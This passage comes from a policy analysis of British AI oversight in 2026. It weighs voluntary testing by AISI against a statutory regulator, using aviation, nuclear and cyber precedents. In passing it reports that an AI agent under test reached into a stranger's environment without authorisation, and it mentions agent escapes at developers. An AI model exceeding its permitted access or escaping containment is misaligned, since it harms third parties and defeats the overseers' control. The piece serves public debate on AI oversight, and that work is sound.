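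AISI responded to this problem mainly by asking METR for an independent review. In August the two were still discussing its scope. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote in their November paper that AISI was sharing the transcripts and relevant access with METR. No METR review of the incident appears to be public as of early December, so it is not known whether METR agrees with AISI's account.

METR's other work on the summer's incidents does not fill this gap. Its August report covered the attack on Hugging Face, and its agreement with Anthropic covers the company's own incidents.

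The value of the review will depend on what METR can examine. Transcripts would let it check the count of 19 actions and the explanation of Mythos 5's reasoning, but these are already the best-documented parts of the incident. METR would also need internal messages, risk assessments and staff interviews to judge AISI's conduct. METR relies on developers for access to models, so it may not be entirely free of pressure from Anthropic. A parliamentary committee could examine AISI's management without that difficulty, though it would need technical help.

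### Did any law require AISI to disclose the incident?

AISI was probably not required to report the incident. The EU and American reporting rules cover developers, and AISI only tests models. Britain's network-security rules probably did not apply either, because the incident is not known to have disrupted an essential or digital service.

British data protection law requires an organisation to report certain breaches of personal data to the Information Commissioner within 72 hours. The agent had researched the maintainers, but looking up public information about someone is not normally such a breach. Its brief access to a stranger's isolated environment is slightly more likely to count, if that environment held personal data. Even then, the law would have required a report to the regulator and perhaps to the person affected, but not a public account.

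The Computer Misuse Act makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime, but it does not require anyone to report it. AISI is part of a ministry, so a member of the public could have requested information about the incident under the Freedom of Information Act. But that person would first have had to suspect an incident, and the government can refuse such requests on national security grounds.

Anthropic may have had a stronger duty to report than AISI. Under the EU's code of practice, the agent's brief access to someone else's environment might count as a serious cybersecurity breach. Anthropic could reply that the breach was too minor to count and happened during a British government test. The public would probably not have seen any report Anthropic filed.

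The British government's October amendment on gathering information after AI incidents would change little in a case like this. Ministers can already question AISI staff, and the amendment would not require them to publish the answers.

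## Whether testing and regulation belong in one body

A government that wants to understand and control frontier models can rely on an institute whose access to them depends on developers' consent, give that institute a legal right of access, set up a regulator beside it, or have one body both test and regulate. British politicians and researchers debated these options through the second half of 2026 because Britain had a respected institute but no AI regulator.

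### Four designs

| Design | Who sees an unreleased model | Who can stop it | Who tells the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary institute alone | The institute, if the developer agrees | The developer | The developer and the institute, as far as each chooses |
| Institute with a legal right of access | The institute | The developer | The institute, on whatever terms the law sets |
| Institute beside a separate regulator | The institute, and the regulator if it can order tests | The regulator | The institute publishes findings, the regulator its decisions |
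| One body that tests and enforces | That body | That body | That body, which may have to hold findings back during a legal case |

AISI and CAISI both rely on developers' voluntary cooperation. This arrangement needs no legislation, and developers have shared a good deal under it, but the government has no recourse if a developer refuses.

A legal right of access would settle little beyond who sees the model. With that right, AISI could have demanded access to Mythos 5.1 in September, but Anthropic would still have decided whether to release it. The law would also have to specify who penalises a refusal. If AISI imposed the penalty itself, it would become a regulator in a small way. Having a court impose it instead would keep AISI out of enforcement.

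A separate regulator could act on the institute's results. South Korea has a rough version of this, since its institute studies models while the science minister can order a company to correct a violation. It is hard to decide how much the institute should tell the regulator. Developers may start to treat the institute's testers as enforcers if it shares everything, but a regulator that is told nothing has to find the same problems again, probably with fewer experts.

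In a combined body, the testers and enforcers are colleagues, so this difficulty mostly disappears. The EU's AI Office is the closest example, but its record is still short.

### What British critics proposed

Before the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued that Britain's new AI safety institute was failing to provide proper assurance that AI systems were safe. It recommended replacing voluntary access with statutory powers, and working with each sector's regulators to run more tests of AI in the settings where it is used.

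Its report of 13 July 2026 went further and asked for a dedicated regulator. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the regulator would compel access for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when someone identified a harm. The report praised AISI's technical ability but found it disconnected from regulatory action. Setting release conditions is probably the most useful of these powers, because the regulator could limit a model to vetted customers. Anthropic already does this voluntarily with Mythos.

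The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, reached a similar view in September. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, it called for a single AI regulator and pointed out that Britain's existing regulators can neither test a system before release nor block it. The committee was also concerned about ordinary uses of AI, such as automated decisions that people cannot challenge. A regulator with that remit would need many skills that AISI lacks, and might have little time for frontier models.

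Campaigners and think tanks disagree about whether AISI should become a regulator. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes turning it into an independent regulator that could order the shutdown of a model, with a scientific group to advise its board. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposes making AISI independent of its ministry but keeping it out of regulation, so that companies continue to trust it. AISI would develop tests, promote common international methods and support outside assessors.

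Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that people who think AISI already provides enough protection mistake an adviser for a regulator.

### The Commons committee's ten gaps

The most detailed British proposal is the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. Its inquiry opened on 13 October with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. MPs put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then heard from AISI and senior officials, as the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes.

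The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. Four concern what the government can find out. It has no legal right to access models, no independent verification of safety claims, no required safety evidence before release and no mandatory incident reports. Three more concern control, as the government cannot halt a deployment, has few controls on training and internal use, and lacks safeguards for irreversible releases. The committee also wanted definitions of acceptable risk, better routes to compensation and more protection for whistleblowers.

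Britain could close some of these gaps without a new regulator. For instance, Parliament could protect whistleblowers through employment law and let courts decide claims for compensation. The argument for a regulator depends more on what happens when a company and the government disagree about safety. The committee objects that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action in that case. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite AISI's finding on supply-chain attacks, and although that decision may have been right, no British official had a say in it.

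The hearings gave MPs reasons to doubt that companies alone should decide whether their models are safe to release. SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, reports that developers promised not to release unsafe models but applied different safety thresholds and judged for themselves whether they had met them. Former employees described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial reasons to keep quiet. The committee did not compare the safety of models released under different thresholds, so the evidence is stronger on companies' motives than on the safety of their models.

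The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, with a regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training or testing, delay or ban a deployment, and suspend a service. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to give evaluators meaningful access, and any material change to a system would require a new assessment.

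Under this plan, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would supply the evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. Elected politicians should decide the acceptable risk because testing a model on a cyber range cannot determine how much danger is worth accepting for a better medicine. Keeping AISI out of that decision would also protect its measurements, since a tester that set the limit too might be tempted to design a test that the model would comfortably pass or fail.

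The plan has a serious practical limit because, as the committee accepts, companies based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. A British order to pause training would have little effect on a data centre in Texas. The power to ban deployment is more realistic because it concerns what a company sells in Britain.

### The government's defence of voluntary testing

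Ministers have defended the present design without promising to keep it. When asked in April about compulsory safety assessments for AI with dangerous offensive abilities, Narayan said the government wanted to regulate most AI systems at the point of use, according to Hansard. This approach leaves a hospital's AI to the health regulators, for example, but does little about a hacking model that no regulated organisation has yet used.

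The Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) records the fuller defence he gave on 8 July. He argued that Britain was the only country apart from the United States that could test closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. He knew of no country, at least outside the United States, that had obtained such access by statute. He credited Britain's access to AISI's skill, so he argued that anyone who wanted a different method had to show that it would work better.

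The Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard questioned how useful this access was. He said AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards and had only interim results on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a compressed testing period. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models and offered the committee more detail. When Maynard asked about preventing a release, Narayan conceded, "We cannot stop those models," and added that Britain could not stop capable Chinese models either. He thought the country should prepare for the risks instead of expecting to contain them.

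In August, after the escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic, Narayan told Reuters that public safety mattered more than "obsessing only with the mechanism". According to ITPro's *Reports*, he would consider compulsory testing if regulation came to seem useful.

It is sensible to judge a system by its results, and these got worse the next month, when AISI lost some of its access. The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* reported concern that Britain's cooperative approach might no longer be enough. Access returned in October, so Narayan can still argue that persuasion works, but the loss showed that he was right in July to call Britain's access "very tenuous".

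The UK government has rejected a "kill switch" for emergencies, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. A private member's bill to prohibit superintelligent AI lacks government backing and is unlikely to become law. Governments normally answer a select committee within two months, so the reply to *Guardrails for growth* would be due in mid-January 2027. No formal response seems to have appeared by early December.

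### The Manchester Compact

Burnham's main proposal is for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain leads in 2027, to agree a Manchester Compact at its summit on 27 and 28 November that year. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a release from 10 Downing Street, describes four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

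Two of these overlap with what the Commons committee wants, but the release does not identify who would enforce them. G20 declarations are not legally binding, so each government would still have to choose a regulator, an institute or neither. The United States and China would also have to agree to the compact. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, which could settle Britain's arrangements sooner. According to SCL, the Commons committee insists that international talks must not delay safeguards at home and wants the government's G20 objectives within three months.

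Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which gives him a modest reason to keep it separate from a British regulator. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI can act as an honest broker partly because it belongs to neither AI superpower. Foreign governments might be warier of its tests if it also enforced British law against their companies.

### Air accident investigators

Supporters of separation can point to aviation. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch is part of the Department for Transport but independent of the Civil Aviation Authority, which handles certification and licensing. The American equivalent, the National Transportation Safety Board, began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation. Congress made it fully independent in 1974 so that it could criticise the department's agencies, including the aviation regulator.

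Under international rules, an air accident investigation is meant to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. A pilot who admits a mistake can help investigators without necessarily giving the police a confession. After a jet crashed at the Shoreham air show in 2015 and killed 11 people, the police asked the High Court for material held by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch. The court released film from the cockpit but refused to release the pilot's statements to investigators.

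The example of the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) supports the claim that people talk more freely to a body that cannot punish them. But it does not support voluntary access, because AAIB inspectors can take the wreckage and demand records without the airline's consent. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has no such right.

The comparison with aviation is also weak because air accident investigators start work after a crash, whereas AISI mostly tests models before release. In aviation, the regulator approves a new aircraft before it carries passengers. If AISI's tests are like that approval, the comparison supports giving them to the regulator. The AAIB is a better model for an investigator of AI incidents, including ones like AISI's own in July. Even then, the investigator would have to deal with incidents that are less obvious than a plane crash, since evidence of an agent's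 break-in can go unread in a developer's records for months.

### The end of the Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civil nuclear power and regulated it. Critics complained that it neglected reactor safety to help the industry grow, and in the early 1970s some of its own experts doubted that its rules on emergency cooling were strict enough. In the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, Congress abolished the commission and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and development to a separate energy agency.

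Congress separated nuclear regulation from promotion, not from testing, though people sometimes cite this history as an argument against combining AI testing with regulation. The same act gave the new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, its own research office so that it could check the industry's safety claims. It also required the energy agency to help with that research, so the commission has been able to use national laboratories that it does not own.

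The lesson for Britain concerns ministers more than AISI. Narayan oversees AI safety and also tries to attract AI investment. He told MPs in July that one of his first acts in the job was to negotiate for 100,000 AI chips to come to Britain. A regulator that answered to the same minister would have some of the old commission's problem, even if it shared no staff with AISI.

The comparison fails in other ways. A nuclear plant stays in one place, takes years to build and needs a licence from the country it stands in. A developer can train a model abroad and offer it in Britain immediately. Nobody can recall an open-weight model by closing a site once it has been released.

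### What the cyber agency tells the data regulator

The NCSC and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, offer the closest precedent for an institute working alongside a regulator. A company that suffers a cyberattack may want the NCSC's help but fear that the ICO will fine it for poor security. The two bodies signed a memorandum in September 2023 to address this fear. The NCSC promised not to pass on information shared in confidence unless the organisation consented first, and the ICO promised to consider reducing a penalty if the organisation had worked with the NCSC.

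An AI regulator could easily copy the second promise. A developer that had invited AISI to test a model and acted on the results would pay a smaller fine if something later went wrong. Companies would then have a reason to cooperate even if AISI could harm them.

The NCSC's promise of confidentiality would be harder for AISI to copy. It works in cybersecurity partly because companies must report many personal data breaches to the ICO anyway, so the regulator can learn of them without the NCSC. No British law requires an AI developer to report an escaped agent to anyone. A hacked company is also usually the victim and wants the attack to stop, but an AI developer may want to release a model that worries the testers. If AISI needed the developer's consent to warn a regulator about that model, the regulator could miss the most important cases.

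A better rule for AI would keep ordinary findings confidential but require AISI to give the regulator evidence of serious danger, with or without the developer's consent. Parliament would have to define serious danger in advance. If the definition were vague, developers would assume that everything they shared might reach the regulator.

### The case for one body

Few people can test a frontier model well, and governments pay them less than companies do. Mint's *AI oversight* puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million and describes it as the best-funded agency that tests these models. A new regulator trying to build a similar team would probably recruit from AISI. The EU unit, which has about 36 people, is an example of a regulator that has powers but struggles to hire.

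A separate regulator would not need its own testers. It could employ enough engineers to understand an AISI report and spot a bad one, then ask AISI or a private evaluator for further tests. The American nuclear regulator's use of national laboratories shows this can work. But AISI would have to run tests it had not chosen, and its researchers might leave rather than run them.

A combined body might also act faster. It could have briefly delayed Astra's release while its testers finished their experiments. But much of the delay in regulation comes from legal procedure. The EU Commission has to hear from a company before fining it, even if the Commission's testers and lawyers work closely together. A separate regulator with the power to order temporary measures could also act quickly, after a phone call from AISI.

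People also lose information when they write a report for another organisation. A tester who has watched hundreds of runs may have a well-founded suspicion that never gets into the summary. The Medicare breach showed how slowly information can move even within one government. Staff exchanges and shared access to test records would reduce both problems but not eliminate them, so this loss and delay is probably the best argument for a single body.

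However, a combined body would be in an awkward position whenever its own work went wrong. If AISI had been the regulator in the summer of 2026, it would have been investigating the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic while explaining its own incidents. A body that had approved a model would also have a reason to play down a later test showing that the model was dangerous. Developers might also share less with a combined body, although there is little evidence for this.

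On balance, keeping testing and regulation separate seems better for Britain, provided that the regulator can order tests and AISI must report serious dangers. Without those two links, the new regulator could have legal powers but too little information to know when to use them.

### Would companies leave a small market?

One objection to any new regulator, whether or not it is combined with the testing body, is that American companies might release their models late in Britain, or not at all, if testing were compulsory. The regulator would then have no models to regulate, and British companies would fall behind. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) reports that researchers warned MPs in July not to count on continued access to the most advanced AI.

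Britain is not such a small market, though. Reuters, in The Business Times, ranks it third in the world for AI, after the United States and China. Companies still sell models in the EU, where the Commission can demand access and impose large fines. Britain also lost access to some American models in June and September without passing any law.

The University of Surrey recommends that countries negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. A guarantee from Washington would help with the kind of request the White House made in September. A change of policy there might end the guarantee, but such a change also ended the companies' promises.

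Some developers now say they want compulsory rules. TechRadar's *British lawmakers are finally getting serious about AI regulation* reports that OpenAI favours national legislation with independent assessments and rules on when to slow or stop development. Amodei has proposed principles for AI legislation that include testing, auditing and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK. TechRadar notes that a rich company can afford such tests more easily than a small rival, so OpenAI's support is at least partly self-interested. That support still makes a boycott of Britain over a well-designed testing law less likely. A badly designed law, or one that clashed with American demands, might still provoke one.

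### Would the rules go out of date?

Narayan and others also worry about setting fixed rules for a technology that changes every few months. A law written in 2023 might have required tests of a chatbot's answers and ignored agents. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) explains that any testing duty would have to specify whether it covered only the base model or also an agent with tools, passwords and access to networks. A model that is fairly harmless on its own can be dangerous as part of such an agent.

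Parliament could put the lasting duties, such as giving access to models and preventing serious harm, in the law and let the regulator update the technical details. The Tony Blair Institute favours a flexible bill of this kind, and the Commons committee also wants regulation that can adapt. AISI could advise on new tests as models changed, which would be easier if it were separate from the regulator but worked closely with it.

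Letting officials write rules later gives the regulator flexibility, but companies cannot plan for rules they have not seen, and MPs get less chance to examine them. The regulator could publish drafts, explain its evidence and let developers appeal. This would slow it down a little, but it would probably still move faster than Parliament, which has not passed the AI bill that the government elected in 2024 led people to expect.

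### The White House accord

A government can also leave control to the companies and have private auditors check them. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI accepted this approach in a voluntary accord they signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The accord has no legal force. It covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor at each company, according to the Associated Press and others.

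Under the accord, the company decides how much of a model an auditor sees. Only the company can stop a release, and it has no legal duty to tell the public what the auditor found. In these respects the accord resembles the voluntary institute, except that the tester is a private firm with a commercial interest in keeping the company as a client.

The agreement has advantages over a British regulator. The companies signed it in the country where most of them train their models, so the controls can cover a model long before it goes on sale. Private auditors can pay their staff market salaries. A board committee may also stop a reckless project more quickly than any official could, if its members are independent and well informed.

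Financial auditing suggests that the accord is missing a public overseer. American companies have long paid private firms to check their accounts, but the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 showed how badly this could fail. The next year Congress created a public board, which now registers and inspects the auditors and can discipline them.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that Britain's AISI help define what evaluators of AI in critical infrastructure must be able to do, and that the UK Accreditation Service certify firms that meet the standard. The government could then buy only from certified firms. AISI would need a wider mandate for this, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching its technical staff.

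Certification would make bad audits less likely, but a company could still release a model against an auditor's advice, and the accord would not give any government the power to stop the release.
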